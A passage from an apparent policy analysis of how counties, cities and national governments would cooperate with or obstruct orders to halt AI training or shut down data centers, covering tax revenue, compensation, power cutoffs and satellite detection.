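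The county that hosts the data center has almost no reason to obstruct enforcement, since its tax revenue doesn't depend on whether the servers are training a model or answering questions. A low chance of being caught would therefore matter mainly to the developer, which might gain billions by training in secret.

A developer's home city or state has more to lose from a refused license than the distant county that hosts the data center, because it may rely on employees' income tax or on the prestige of a successful laboratory. The figures in the table suggest that a city like San Francisco or Hangzhou would help a developer hide a training run. It could do so only if it had a relevant power, such as a role in safety assessments, control of the courts or the first review of applications. Ireland had that kind of role under the GDPR, and the EU avoided creating one for general-purpose models.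 A country that assigned inspection to the home city would recreate this problem.

#### The shutdown of an operating site

An order to close a running data center is the limit most similar to the coal closures. The county may have promised the revenue to teachers, and other businesses may depend on the site. In the table, even near-certain detection isn't enough to make the county comply. The central government would also have to pay more than 52.5 in compensation, spread over several years so that it could stop paying if the site restarted.

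Local cooperation would matter most if the company resisted. Someone would have to deliver the order, enter the building, cut the power and keep it off. Washington could order a private power company to stop supplying a site, but in Memphis and Denton the city owns the electricity utility, so the order would go to an arm of the local government. Cutting the grid connection would not stop a site with its own gas turbines, such as xAI's. Many data centers hold several customers' machines, so an inspector might have to work out which halls to close without cutting off other customers, such as a hospital.

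If the center can do all this with its own staff, the county loses the revenue whether or not it cooperates and, like the American coal states, does better to cooperate in exchange for T. Detection would be fairly reliable at a site that had to shut down completely, since satellites can pick up the heat from a large data center. A partial shutdown that stopped only training would be much harder to check.

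A short pause would affect state and local revenue differently. Virginia counties tax servers on their value, not on how much the owner uses them, so Loudoun would lose little in three months if the machines stayed where they were. California could lose revenue sooner, because share prices would react on the day of the announcement, and income from stock pay and capital gains would follow. California might therefore have the most to lose at first but no site to switch off, so its officials would have more reason to fight the pause in Washington than to obstruct its enforcement locally.
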